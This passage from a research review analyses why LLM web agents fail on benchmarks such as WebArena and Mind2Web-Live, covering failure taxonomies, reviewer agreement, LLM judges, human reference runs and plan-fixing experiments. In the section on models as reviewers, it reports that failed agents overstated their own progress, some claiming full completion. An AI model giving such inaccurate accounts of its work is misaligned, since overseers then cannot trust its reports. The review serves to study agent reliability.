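The counts also come from an unusual agent. Its guide supplied part of the decomposition and its memory recorded progress, so it had help with two of the problems that a diagnosis might otherwise find. It also performed poorly for an agent running GPT 5.5. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *WEBXSKILL* that the older GPT-5, without their added skill library, completed 59.7% of a cleaned set of 154 WebArena tasks in up to 30 steps. The task sets and limits differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest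 that some of the scrolling came from the program around GPT 5.5. The 43% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often web agents loop in general.

### How current agents do

In *WebArena-Pro*, Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 300 tasks in 20 web applications, including email, design, accounting and travel booking. Each agent could take up to 50 browser actions per task. They ran some models in GenericAgent, a simple program that asks for reasoning and an action at each step. They ran others in programs designed for coding (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode), which also gave the model a command line, files and helper agents.

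| Program | Model | All tasks | One site | Several sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT 6.1 Sol | 62.3% | 67.2% | 52.1% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.3% | 65.7% | 55.2% |
| OpenCode | Kimi 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 66.2% | 49.0% |
| OpenCode | Qwen 3.8 Max Prime | 55.7% | 59.8% | 46.9% |
| OpenCode | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.0% | 52.9% | 37.5% |
| GenericAgent | Gemma 4 31B | 30.3% | 38.2% | 13.5% |
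| GenericAgent | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with direct audio and video | 30.3% | 35.8% | 18.8% |
| GenericAgent | Claude Opus 4.7 | 25.3% | 32.8% | 9.4% |
| GenericAgent | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 23.7% | 29.4% | 11.5% |
| GenericAgent | Gemma 4 26B | 22.3% | 27.5% | 11.5% |
| GenericAgent | Qwen 3.8 27B | 15.7% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| GenericAgent | Qwen 3.6 27B | 13.0% | 17.2% | 4.2% |
| GenericAgent | Qwen 3.5 9B | 5.0% | 5.4% | 4.2% |

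Gemini 3.1 Pro ran in both kinds of program. It completed 29.3% of tasks in GenericAgent, without direct audio and video, and 48.0% in OpenCode. The model was the same, so the program and its tools account for most or all of the difference.

The program also appears to affect how runs fail. Claude Opus 4.7 failed 224 tasks in GenericAgent, and 155 of those runs (69%) hit the 50-action limit. The five agents in coding programs failed 633 times, and only 92 of those runs (14.5%) hit the limit. For Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, the share was 3.5%. Running out of steps would therefore be the main failure in a study of Claude Opus 4.7 in GenericAgent but a rare one in a study of Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5.

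Agents in coding programs more often stopped on their own with part of the work missing, and 59% of their failed runs had earned partial credit. Kerboua and colleagues give examples of the failures but do not count each type. Codex created six files locally but did not finish uploading them to the online folder the user wanted. Claude Code stopped after concluding that a page the user wanted to publish did not exist, although the other agents found it. OpenCode with Kimi gathered the details for a sales order from two applications and filled in the form in a third, but reached the limit before saving. In GenericAgent, one model built a table of product ratings for the category "Gadget" when the task required "Electronics". Gemini, also in GenericAgent, spent all 50 actions in a ticketing system without opening the application where it had to write its summary.

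Success rates on older benchmarks are similar, though some of the models are older too. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-5's success rate to 69.5% on their WebArena subset by giving it tested routines for common operations. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of about four billion parameters to reach 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites. The best agents still fail about a third of the tasks on each of these benchmarks, so there are many failed runs to label.

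### Why the breakdowns disagree

Three more studies break failed runs down by type. Yang and colleagues examined 100 failures of their small model on live sites. In *WebNavigator* (2026), a program maps each website in advance. The model describes the page it needs, and the program finds it and takes the agent there. The researchers read all of this agent's failed runs on WebArena, a total of about 300 based on its success rate. In *GTA*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) generated questions that require information from at least two pages, and sampled 100 failures from agents running on GPT-4o.

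| Study | Model and sites | Failures | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan and colleagues | GPT 5.5 with memory and guide, copies of sites | 102 | Loops 43%, premature answers 13%, unfinished exploration 13%, invalid commands 9%, incomplete forms 8%, other 15% |
| *WebNavigator* | Gemini 2.5 Pro with a map of each site, copies of sites | About 300 | Execution 58.7%, faulty answer key or environment 19.8%, wrong page retrieved 12.4%, step limit 9.1% |
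| Yang and colleagues | Small trained model, live sites | 100 | Access and environment 51%, reasoning and constraint tracking 27%, grounding and interaction 13%, task definition or judge 9% |
| Huang, Huang and colleagues | GPT-4o, public sites | 100 | Missed a required page 90%, stopped early 40%, relied too much on the search box 40% |

The findings differ partly because the agents were tested on different sites. Live websites block automated visitors, show pop-ups and lose connections. WebArena uses local copies of sites, such as a shop, that are designed to avoid these problems, so half of the failures that Yang and colleagues report could hardly occur there.

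The agent's design also affects which failures occur. An agent with a map rarely fails to find a page, so most of its remaining failures happen after it reaches the page. In GTA, however, 90% of failed runs missed a page that the task required. This is partly due to the questions, which the researchers wrote so that no single page would contain the answer. The figure also gives little indication of why the agents missed the pages. Huang, Huang and colleagues mention misread links and navigation loops, and an agent that stopped early would also miss pages.

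Their percentages add up to 170% because one run can have several labels. A run that stopped early and missed a page counts under both. In the other three studies, each run gets only one label, so a reviewer who sees both problems has to choose. The 13% rate of premature answers in the WebArena-Lite audit therefore can't be compared directly with the 40% rate of early stops in GTA. The models and tasks also differed.

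Labels with similar names can also cover different kinds of failure. In *WebNavigator*, "execution failure" means that the agent reached the right page but then gave a wrong answer, used the wrong format, missed a constraint or misjudged whether it had finished. *WebNavigator* attributes all of these errors to the model's limited reasoning. But a wrong format may come from an unclear instruction, and the agent may have missed a constraint because its plan never included it. The 58.7% figure shows where the failures happened but doesn't establish their causes.

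Excluding failures that lie outside the agent reduces some of the disagreement. Without environment and benchmark problems, reasoning and constraint tracking make up 27 of the remaining 40 failures (68%) in the figures of Yang and colleagues. The same exclusion raises the share of execution failures in *WebNavigator* from 58.7% to 73%. Both studies then attribute most of the agent's own failures to what it did with information it could reach. The results match only roughly, though, and sampling error alone is considerable. If the 100 runs are a random sample, an observed 27% is compatible with a true share of about 19% to 36%.

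### One label, several causes

None of these breakdowns has a category called "context drift" or one for incoherent decomposition. The closest category, "reasoning and constraint tracking" in the study by Yang and colleagues, combines lost constraints with other reasoning errors. Kerboua and colleagues also list constraint tracking among their explanations but give no count. We therefore can't work out how often web agents drift by adding up the published figures.

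Translating the labels does not solve the problem, because most of them could apply to a failure with any of the causes. The table below uses the jacket example from the first section, with its 80-euro limit and delivery date. "Environment" here includes the program around the model.

| Label | Context drift | Bad decomposition | Grounding | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | The task stops guiding the agent, which rereads the same page | The plan has no subgoal for what comes after this page | The agent keeps clicking the wrong element | The page does not load, or sends the agent back |
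| Premature answer | The agent meant to check the delivery date, but the deadline lost its influence | No subgoal covers the delivery date | The agent opens the wrong jacket and reads its date | The site blocks the page with the date |
| Missed constraint | The agent applies the price limit early on and later ignores it | No subgoal includes the limit | The agent selects the wrong price range | The site's filter does not work |
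| Unfinished exploration | The agent wanders off to unrelated pages | The subgoals lead to the wrong part of the site | Wrong clicks use up the actions | Slow or blocked pages use up the actions |
| Incomplete form | The agent turns to something else before saving | The plan has no step for saving | The agent clicks the wrong button | The limit ends the run before the agent can save |
| Invalid command | Unlikely | Unlikely | The agent writes the command incorrectly | The program rejects a notation that its prompt suggests |

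Only "invalid command" narrows the search for a cause much. Some labels also have causes that the table doesn't list. An agent can loop because it has no record of its past actions, as in the canned-fruit example, or answer too soon because it is wrong about something on the page.

To label drift, a reviewer has to look at more than one step. The trajectory should show the agent acting on a constraint, for instance by setting a price filter or rejecting a jacket as too expensive, and later breaking that constraint when it could have kept to it. The reviewer also has to rule out a wrong click or a misread price. To label a decomposition fault, the reviewer needs to see the agent's subgoals. If the agent never wrote them down, the reviewer has to guess what they were.

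Kerboua and colleagues classify the ratings table for "Gadget" as an error in a filter, sort or exact constraint, but the table alone doesn't show what caused the error. Drift is a possible explanation if the agent had looked for "Electronics" earlier in the run. If the agent was reasoning about "Electronics" when it selected "Gadget", the fault is more likely to be grounding.

### Whether two reviewers would agree

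Gan and colleagues sent ambiguous runs to a second reviewer and settled disagreements by rechecking the recorded evidence. They explain that agreement statistics should cover only runs that two people labelled independently, but they don't report any, so it is unclear whether another team would get the same counts.

The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

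κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two reviewers who assigned labels at random, in the proportions found in the WebArena-Lite audit, would agree on about 16% of runs, mostly because both would often choose "scroll oscillation". With that much chance agreement, a kappa of 0.3 would mean that reviewers agreed on about 41% of runs (0.16 + 0.3 × 0.84).

A value that low is realistic for judgements about web tasks. Huang, Huang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.3 among their three human evaluators, whose work included rating how complex and realistic the tasks were. They do not say that this kappa applies to the failure labels. Deciding whether a command was invalid is presumably easier than rating realism, but deciding whether an agent "materially" lowered its chances could be just as hard.

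Two reviewers may agree on a label but disagree on the step where the run failed. For example, both may write "premature answer" while one blames the step where the agent skipped a page and the other blames the step where it answered. An audit meant to locate failures should therefore report agreement on both the label and the step.

### Models as reviewers

Reading hundreds of trajectories is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models to do some of it. Most measurements of these models' accuracy cover how well they judge whether the agent met a requirement or completed the task, which is easier than identifying why it failed.

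In WebArena-Pro, people wrote a short list of criteria for each task, such as "a file named 'Client Meeting Update' exists". Programs check the criteria they can, and a language model judges the rest. Kerboua and colleagues compared this judge with human annotators on 300 runs. It agreed with them on 89.5% of the criteria, ranging from 83.1% to 96.9% depending on which model had produced the run. Percent agreement can make a judge look better than it is when most criteria have the same outcome. The weakest agent met about 17% of its criteria on the whole benchmark, so a judge that rejected everything would be right roughly 83% of the time for that agent, if the annotated runs were typical.

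These criteria can help locate a failure. Some depend on others, and if an earlier one fails, the scoring program also marks those that depend on it as failed. The earliest unmet criterion therefore shows at which requirement the run broke down, but not which action was responsible. If the file does not exist, the agent may have forgotten to save it, clicked the wrong button or never planned to create it.

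Yang and colleagues trained a small model to judge whether whole runs had succeeded, using GPT-4.1's verdicts as the standard. On 500 new runs, it agreed with GPT-4.1 89.8% of the time. On 1,302 runs by other agents, only 72.8% of the runs it passed were successes, and it identified 72.5% of all successes. They consider these figures lower bounds, because those runs lacked some of the information used to train the judge. Still, the results show that a judge's accuracy on one agent may not carry over to another.

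None of these figures measures how often a model finds the responsible step. Finding that step is harder than reaching a verdict, because a run of 25 actions has 25 possible answers and a verdict has only two. A fair test would need runs in which several people had independently marked the first consequential error, and a rule for whether a near miss counts. Their level of agreement would also limit what the test could show, since a model can't be reliably right where the reviewers don't know the answer. It is more cautious to have people check every label a model proposes, as Duan and colleagues did.

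An agent's own account of its progress is less reliable than a reviewer's. In 18 of the 102 failed runs in the WebArena-Lite audit, the agent wrote in its notes that the task was at least 80% complete, and in seven of those it wrote 100%. The reviewers also checked progress against the website in 40 failed runs that had used up all their actions. At their best point, these runs had reached an average of 56% of their subgoals, and none had reached all of them.

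### What a label cannot prove about cause

To call an error consequential is to claim that the run would probably have gone better without it. One can write this as a change in the chance of success. Let V(h) be the chance of completing the task from history h with the actions that remain. The first consequential error is then the earliest step t at which

V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ) ≥ δ

where δ is the smallest drop that counts as material. A reviewer sees a single run and has to estimate both chances by eye, with no agreed value for δ.

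This definition suits sudden mistakes better than gradual ones. Suppose the chance of success falls by five percentage points at each of ten steps, from 60% to 10%, as the task loses its influence on the agent. If δ is ten points, no single step qualifies, even though the run has lost most of its chance of success. The reviewer would probably choose the first visible effect, such as the click on a jacket for 95 euros, and label it a wrong value. The method therefore tends to hide context drift.

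The definition also leaves open whose chance of success V measures. Suppose the task is to buy a jacket that arrives by Friday, and the agent never checks delivery dates. If V is the agent's own chance of success, it is low from the start, and perhaps no later action lowers it much. If V is the chance that a competent person would succeed after taking over the browser, it stays high while the wrong jacket is in the basket, because the person can still remove it, and drops when the agent pays. An annotator using the first reading would find no error in the actions, and one using the second would blame the payment. Both would miss the actual fault, which is that the agent never planned to check the delivery date.

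Researchers can test a label by correcting the labelled step and rerunning the agent from there. One retry proves little, because language models often act differently from run to run. If the correction raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%, it takes about 100 runs of each version to detect the difference with reasonable confidence. With 20 runs of each, the standard error of the difference is about 15 percentage points, nearly as large as the 20-point effect. Gan and colleagues ran each task once per setting.

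Reviewers who know that a run failed tend to find something to blame. The counts would be more informative if reviewers labelled successful runs in the same way, without knowing the result of any run. Duan and colleagues found that agents make mistakes in successful runs too. If long bouts of scrolling are nearly as common in those runs, scrolling may have little effect on the outcome. The WebArena-Lite audit labelled only failures, so its 32 cases of scroll oscillation cannot show how much scrolling reduced the chance of success.

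## Comparing agents with human reference runs

Anyone who labels a failed run has to judge what the agent should have done. A recorded human solution of the same task provides a fixed standard for that judgement, and a program can use it to check thousands of steps that nobody has time to read. Shahnovsky and Dror recorded such solutions for WebArena and used them to compare an agent that decides one step at a time with one that writes a full plan first.

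### The human runs and the two agents

Shahnovsky and Dror did the WebArena tasks themselves and recorded each step as a type of action and the name of a page element, for example "Click the 'Go' button". They completed 794 of the 812 tasks and left out the other 18 because they were unsure how to do them. Each completed task therefore has one *reference trajectory*, a human solution used as the standard of comparison.

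Some of these references may be wrong. Zhou and colleagues reported 78.24% human success when they introduced the benchmark, while Shahnovsky and Dror report 97.8%. More practice may explain the difference, but Shahnovsky and Dror do not mention running the benchmark's checking programs on their own runs. They also cite a count of 161 WebArena tasks that nobody can complete. If that count is right, at least 143 of the 794 references belong to impossible tasks, and it is unclear which steps an agent should match there. Other tasks are ambiguous. *WebArena Verified*, an audit of all 812 tasks, clarified instructions and repaired faulty checks.

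Both agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The step-by-step agent is WebArena's own baseline with a slightly revised prompt. The planning agent, which wrote the map plan, receives its plan again at every step. Each run could last up to 30 steps. The sampling temperature was 1.0, so the same agent can easily take a different route on another run. Shahnovsky and Dror report no repeated runs.

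### Five metrics

Each metric is a ratio calculated for a single run and then averaged over the tasks:

score = (1/N) Σₖ rₖ

where N is the number of tasks and rₖ is the ratio for task k. A higher score is always better.

| Metric | Ratio for one run |
|---|---|
| Step success | human steps that the agent matched / all human steps |
| Recovery | recoveries / deviations |
| Repetitiveness | 1 − (repeated actions / all actions) |
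| Element accuracy | steps where the executed action matches the announced one / all agent steps |
| Partial success | requirements that the final answer meets / all requirements |

A *deviation* is an agent step that does not fulfil the human step currently due, and a *recovery* is a later action that fulfils one of the remaining human steps. The ratio of recoveries to deviations is 0/0 for a run that never leaves the human path, and Shahnovsky and Dror do not say how they count such runs. An action counts as repeated if it is the same as the one just before it. Partial success applies only to tasks whose answer has several required parts. For example, an agent asked which US states border Connecticut scores 1/3 if it names only Massachusetts, because it missed New York and Rhode Island.

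In the definition of element accuracy, the "planned" action is the one given in the model's reasoning just before it acts, so even the agent without a plan has a planned action at every step. The metric does not measure whether an agent kept to its full plan, which is the definition of plan adherence in other studies.

A language model judges whether two steps match. It ignores differences in wording and capitalization, but not in dates or names. For step success, it goes through the human steps in order and pairs each with the first unused agent step that matches. Its instructions do not require the agent's matching steps to follow the human order, so an agent that presses "Save" before typing the new price gets the same score as one that types the price first, although misordered steps are one form of incoherent decomposition.

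Shahnovsky and Dror do not report how often this judge agreed with people. The nearest available figures come from Qian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WebGraphEval*, who had a model rewrite differently worded actions in a standard form. Human annotators agreed with the model in 376 of 411 cases (91%). When a model had to decide whether a step was necessary for the task, agreement fell to 78%. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, tested 12 language models as judges against expert reviews of web-agent runs and found that none excelled on every benchmark. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends auditing a judge against human-labelled runs before treating its scores as evidence.

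### The smartphone example

Shahnovsky and Dror illustrate their metrics with an invented task, "Show me all smartphones". The human needs three steps and the agent takes six.

| Step | Human | Agent announces | Agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Click "Products" | Click "About Us" | Click "About Us" |
| 2 | Click "Electronics" | Click "Products" | Click "Products" |
| 3 | Click the "Smartphones" filter | Click "Electronics" | Click "Electronics" |
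| 4 | | Scroll down | Scroll down |
| 5 | | Click the "Smartphones" filter | Click the "Smartphones" filter |
| 6 | | Click the "Smartphones" filter | Click "Back" |

Two of the four scores they print for this run do not follow from the definitions.

| Metric | From the definition | As printed |
|---|---|---|
| Step success | 3/3 = 1 | 1 |
| Recovery | 2/2 = 1 | 1 |
| Repetitiveness | 1 − 0/6 = 1 | 1 − 2/6 ≈ 0.66 |
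| Element accuracy | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 | 5/5 |

The agent states that it will click the filter again but goes back instead. The recorded run therefore contains no repeated actions, but the text gives the count as two. Even if the agent had clicked the filter twice, only the second click would be a repeat, and the score would be 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. The printed fraction for element accuracy omits the mismatched step from its denominator.

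The recovery score is correct only if we count a return to the step the agent had just missed as a recovery and ignore the final click on "Back". The definition does not cover that click because no human step is due by then. If the click counted as a deviation, the score would be 2/3.

These slips probably did not affect the main results. A program that left mismatched steps out of the denominator would report an element accuracy of 100% for every run, and the published averages are lower. The judge's instructions are also to count only the second of two identical actions. But the example is the reader's main guide to the metrics, and it is unreliable for half of the scores it illustrates.

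### What the comparison found

| Measure | Step-by-step | Full plan |
|---|---|---|
| Step success | 82% | 58% |
| Step success, successful runs only | 89% | 63% |
| Recovery | 36% | 31% |
| Repetitiveness (higher means less repetition) | 79% | 81% |
| Element accuracy | 82% | 90% |
| Partial success | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Average length in steps (human runs: 7.9) | 15.0 | 20.2 |

Shahnovsky and Dror conclude that the step-by-step agent stays closer to the human path and returns to it more often, while the planning agent does better on technical measures. They attribute the planning agent's low step success to its plans, which omit essential steps or add unnecessary ones because the agent cannot foresee the pages it will reach. Its runs then leave the human path early and often end in a forced stop.

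The 24-percentage-point gap in step success is large, and the two agents differ mainly in whether the prompt contains a plan, so it is reasonable to conclude that adding the plan changed what the agent did. The other differences are harder to interpret.

Element accuracy and repetitiveness both use the number of agent steps as the denominator, so an agent can improve its scores by adding valid but pointless actions. In Shahnovsky and Dror's results, the planning agent repeated a smaller share of its actions than the step-by-step agent, but more actions per run, roughly 3.8 (19% of 20.2 steps) against 3.2 (21% of 15.0). Their statement that the planning agent produced fewer repeated actions is true only of the share.

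The reported standard deviations for recovery are 0.19 and 0.12. The gap of five points is well beyond chance if these describe the spread across nearly 800 tasks, but could easily be chance if they describe the spread across the five sites. The spread across sites seems more likely, because the planning agent's element accuracy has a standard deviation of only 0.03, and runs of about 20 steps would vary more than that by chance alone.

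The recovery figures are not comparable with the 32.8% that Duan and colleagues found for a GPT-5 agent, because that agent had to recover from an error. Here an agent only has to return to the human path, which it may have left for a good reason.

Partial success was measured over 96 tasks. The step-by-step agent answered 55, declared 17 impossible and stopped early in 24. The planning agent answered 48, declared 20 impossible and stopped early in 28. Incomplete answers were at least as large a problem as the early stops, which Shahnovsky and Dror emphasise. The step-by-step agent's average of 0.22 over all 96 tasks means that its 55 answers contained, on average, at most about 38% of the required parts. For the planning agent, the equivalent maximum is 24%.

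### The success table

The study also reports how many tasks each agent completed, and these figures contradict one another.

| Site | Step-by-step | Full plan | Difference as printed | Correct difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content management | 7.69% | 3.85% | −3.84 | −3.84 |
| GitLab (code hosting) | 12.33% | 10.96% | −1.37 | −1.37 |
| Map | 10.39% | 12.99% | −2.60 | +2.60 |
| Forum | 4.00% | 8.00% | +4.00 | +4.00 |
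| Shop | 5.00% | 2.51% | +4.00 | −2.49 |
| All | 38.41% | 36.29% | −2.12 | −2.12 |

An overall rate has to lie between the lowest and highest rates of its parts, but both totals are about three times the highest site rate. Dihan and colleagues list 187 single-site tasks for the shop, 182 for content management, 180 for GitLab, 109 for the map and 106 for the forum. Weighted by these counts, the site rates give about 8.0% for the step-by-step agent and 7.1% for the planning agent. The table omits the 48 tasks that span several sites, but these cannot explain the difference. If the step-by-step agent had completed all 48, its total would still be only 13.4%.

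The printed totals are close to the sums of the two columns, 39.41 and 38.31. Perhaps someone added the five rates instead of averaging them, but that leaves differences of 1.00 and 2.02 points unexplained.

The site rates are also unlikely to be shares of all 812 tasks, a reading that might otherwise explain the totals. On that reading, the planning agent would have completed about 105 of the 109 map tasks, whereas the much stronger GPT-4o agent that Dihan and colleagues built completed 55.2% of them.

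Results from another agent also make the totals implausible. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) reports results for an agent that could reread all its earlier reasoning. It completed 17.4% of the 812 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, 31.4% with the larger GPT-4o, and 36.2% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in that comparison. WebArena's baseline keeps no such history, so it is unlikely to have reached 38.41% with GPT-4o-mini.

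The table's site rates may cover only part of the benchmark, since no whole number of successes out of 180 GitLab tasks gives 12.33%, and none out of 109 map tasks gives 10.39%. Nine and eight successes out of 73 tasks would give the two GitLab rates, and eight and ten out of 77 would give the two map rates. In that case, the agents could be as little as one task apart on GitLab and two on the map.

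No corrected version resolves these questions. In June 2026, the OSU NLP group's catalogue of agent papers still listed Shahnovsky and Dror's paper only as a preprint from March.

Shahnovsky and Dror use this table to suggest that planning ahead helps in the shop and the forum because pages on those sites have a regular layout. They cite the printed gain of four points in the shop, but the completion rates show that the planning agent completed only half as many shop tasks as the other agent, which leaves only the forum gain to support their explanation.

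They also observe that each agent's overall success rate is close to its recovery rate (38.41% and 36% for one agent, 36.29% and 31% for the other) and infer that recovery tends to go together with completing the task. With success rates near 8%, the two rates are no longer close. Similar rates would be weak evidence anyway, since an agent can recover on one set of tasks and succeed on another.

The success table also does not show which agent completes more tasks. The difference is about one point using the recalculated rates and two using the printed totals, and either could easily be due to chance. The differences in step success and length still hold, because the trajectory metrics do not depend on the success table, except for the row on successful runs.

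### One path among many

WebArena's scoring accepts any valid route to the result, whereas step success credits only steps that match one human run. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025) notes that most datasets contain only one reference path per task, and that people who check runs by hand often count more successes than path matching does. *DynSTEER* (2026) also objects that single-path matching penalises legitimate exploration.

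In Shahnovsky and Dror's results, the planning agent matched only 63% of the human steps even in its successful runs. Each of the other steps was unnecessary for success, replaced by something else, or matched without the judge detecting it. The step-by-step agent matched 89% in successful runs and 82% overall. This implies that it matched about 81% in failed runs if it completed 8% of its tasks, or about 78% if it completed 38%. Either way, its failed runs typically contain nearly as many of the human steps as its successful ones.

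Other agents take different routes through the same tasks. Qian and colleagues collected 4,768 WebArena runs from six agents. The three most successful completed 54% to 65% of the tasks, according to a language-model judge, and averaged 5.3 to 6.0 steps, compared with 7.9 for the human references. These agents may have found shorter routes, but they may also combine several operations in one action. Qian and colleagues found 91 tasks with successful single-step runs, which they attribute to combined operations or to pages that already contained the needed entries.

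Comparisons of run length therefore need care. Shahnovsky and Dror take their agents' longer runs as a sign of unnecessary actions, and some of those actions surely were unnecessary. But a person who already knows the site can go straight to the right page, while an agent has to look for it. *DetourBench* (2026) addresses this in its own measure, which compares each run with the shortest path that a searcher with full knowledge of the environment could find. The measure shows how much longer the run was than that path, but not whether any particular detour was unreasonable. Establishing that would require a reference run by a searcher who knew only what the agent could have known.

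Agents also take extra steps for reasons other than poor planning. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) recorded human solutions for 369 desktop tasks and found that leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. In one agent, 23% of errors came from poor visual grounding, which caused as many as 30 extra steps on a single task.

Researchers have tried several ways around the single path:

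- *ElderBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, collects several human solutions per task and merges equivalent screens into a graph. An action is valid if some person took it from that screen. A good route that no demonstrator tried still counts as wrong.
- The survey of GUI agents describes checking for *critical states*, the screens that any solution has to reach, whatever the route between them. Someone has to identify those states correctly.
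- Qian and colleagues combine runs from many agents into one graph and mark each transition by how often it appears in successful runs. A frequent transition that nearly always ends in failure is a "trap". This needs no human path, but hard tasks may have few successful runs to learn from.
- *AD-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on advertising data, keeps the expert path but reports the match with it separately from correct answers, since neither implies the other.

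Researchers could use any of these methods to score the planning agent more fairly. The gap in step success would shrink if the agent's alternative routes were valid. If a gap remained, it would strengthen the explanation that the agent's plans omit essential steps.

### What a low score can diagnose

Suppose the human reference run for the jacket task has seven steps: search for waterproof jackets, filter by size M, filter by price, open a particular jacket, check the delivery date, add the jacket to the basket and pay. The four agent runs below match it except where noted.

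| Run | Difference from the human run | Step success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context drift | Opens a recommended jacket at 95 euros | 6/7 | Fails |
| Incoherent decomposition | Has no step for the size, and the shop preselects L | 6/7 | Fails |
| Grounding error | Means to filter by size M but clicks the filter for trousers | 6/7 | Fails |
| Valid alternative | Uses the jacket category and sorts by price | 5/7 | Succeeds |

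The three failures have different causes but the same score, and the successful run scores lowest. The other metrics do not distinguish them. In the drift run, the agent opens the wrong jacket and then checks its delivery date. This check matches a later human step, so it counts as a recovery, although the agent never returns to the price limit and ends up paying 95 euros. Element accuracy is perfect in all four runs if the program executes each command as announced, because the agent announced even the wrong click in the third run. Partial success does not apply because the task does not ask for an answer.

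Element accuracy can reveal commands that the program did not execute. Shahnovsky and Dror found malformed scroll commands, as well as valid ones that failed for reasons they could not observe. Repetitiveness can show that an agent is stuck, but it compares each action only with the one before, so it misses loops that alternate between two actions.

None of the five metrics measures how strongly the task influences the agent's choices. The planning agent writes its plan before its first action, so a step missing from the plan is a decomposition fault, if it is a fault at all, rather than context drift. This applies even to the plans that Shahnovsky and Dror say "drift away" from the human steps, which they report are often the source of the agent's failures. A human reference also cannot replace the drift test that swaps the task while keeping the history, because the reference covers only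 one version of the task.

A human reference run can suggest where to look for an agent's error. The first human step without a counterpart in the agent's run is a candidate for the first consequential error. In the map task, this comparison led to the missing travel mode, but it also flagged the "Reverse Directions" button, which the agent did not need because it planned to type in the address. Testing whether a missing step caused a failure would require giving the agent a plan that contains the step and running the task again.

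## Experiments that hold the plan fixed or change it

To test whether faulty plans cause an agent's failures, researchers can give it a sound plan and change nothing else. If the agent then succeeds much more often, its own plans were causing many of the failures. If it still fails, the cause is something other than how it divides the task into subgoals.

Suppose a person writes the plan for the jacket task: filter by size M, filter by price up to 80 euros, find a jacket that arrives by Friday, buy it. If an agent given this plan still pays 95 euros, bad decomposition did not cause the failure. The agent may have drifted from the price limit, clicked the wrong filter or misread a price, or the shop's filter may not work. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, so it does not measure how often agents drift.

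Lobo, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *STRUCTUREDAGENT*, describe a run in which changing the plan changed the result. The agent had to find the driving route between the home cities of the 1980 and 1991 Super Bowl champions. It assumed the cities were Pittsburgh and Washington and went straight to the map. A person then added subgoals to look up each champion's home city first, and the agent found the correct route, from Pittsburgh to East Rutherford, New Jersey. This is a single case, and a second attempt might have succeeded without the new subgoals, but the wrong answer followed directly from the missing look-up.

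### Human plans on live websites

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, ran this experiment on 104 tasks from Mind2Web-Live, a benchmark that uses live websites. Experts had already marked the intermediate points a run must pass through to complete each task. A small OpenAI model, gpt-5-nano, turned these points into short plans, which the researchers corrected by hand. For a task about deals at an amusement park, the human plan has two subgoals: go to the park's page, then go to its ticket store.

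The agent works in three layers:

1. *High-level planning.* The model writes a list of subgoals, or receives the human plan instead.
2. *Low-level execution.* The model chooses actions for the current subgoal. A separate call to a model then checks whether the agent has reached the subgoal, based on the page and the actions so far. If it has not, the agent tries again.
3. *Replanning.* If the agent keeps failing at a subgoal, the model revises the plan once. It either continues from the last completed subgoal or starts over.

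With human plans, gpt-5-nano completed every subgoal in 38.5% of plans and succeeded in 36.4% of tasks. Two other small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, succeeded in 29.2% and 17.3% of tasks. Since more than 60% of tasks failed even with a human plan, Aghzal and colleagues conclude that execution is the main bottleneck.

The human plans had 3.04 subgoals on average. If all subgoals were equally hard and independent, a 38.5% completion rate would mean that gpt-5-nano reached each one about 73% of the time. By that estimate, the model could handle most subgoals but usually failed to complete a whole plan.

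Of all the agent's actions, 34.2% changed nothing on the page. When it opened an address directly, the page did not exist in 32.0% of cases. In 10.4% of failures, it had repeated the same action more than three times. In one run, it had to filter by the "Safety" department but instead clicked a "Safety" link to a page about the company's safety practices.

The share of wasted actions may be somewhat too high, because the agent could also save information or give its final answer, and neither changes the page. Aghzal and colleagues do not say whether they excluded such actions from the count.

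The format in which the model had to express its actions also mattered, so part of what looks like a weakness of the model depends on the program around it. The share of invalid actions was 34.0% when the model wrote out both the type of action and the target, but only 2.0% when it chose from a numbered list of possible actions. The main comparison used a third format, with broader actions such as filling in a form or searching Google, in which 3.0% were invalid.

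### What counts as execution

The experiment rules out faults in the top-level plan, but the agent still has to divide each subgoal into actions. For example, one human-written subgoal is "Set the search criteria to include Audi cars made between 1992 and 2015", which requires a make and two year limits. An agent that sets only the upper limit has decomposed this subgoal badly, but the study counts this as an execution failure.

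The executor's prompts contain the current subgoal, the history and the page, but not the user's original task, so the agent cannot recover a requirement that is missing from its subgoals. The effect is probably small with human plans, because people had checked them for completeness. When the model writes its own plan, an omission does more damage than it would in an agent that sees the original task.

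The agent starts on the right website, but another instruction in the prompt leads it away by allowing the model only to search Google or open an address when the history is empty. Runs with human plans averaged 7.08 actions, so one such step per run makes up about 14% of all actions. Aghzal and colleagues report that 16.7% of actions took place outside the required website. They explain this as a fallback for when the agent is stuck, but the instruction may account for much of it.

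Some failures may have nothing to do with the agent. Live websites change after experts annotate them. Access and environment problems made up about half of the live-site failures that Yang, Wu and colleagues labelled. Aghzal and colleagues don't count these problems separately, so their count of execution failures may include many of them.

The judge, gpt-5-nano, adds further uncertainty. It checked the subgoals and final results for all three models, including itself. The researchers compared 50 verdicts of each kind with their own and agreed with 41 of the subgoal verdicts (82%) and 43 of the final ones (86%). An 18% error rate per subgoal is large when the agent appears to fail only about 27% of subgoals. A wrong rejection can also cause a failure, because the agent then keeps working on a subgoal it has already reached.

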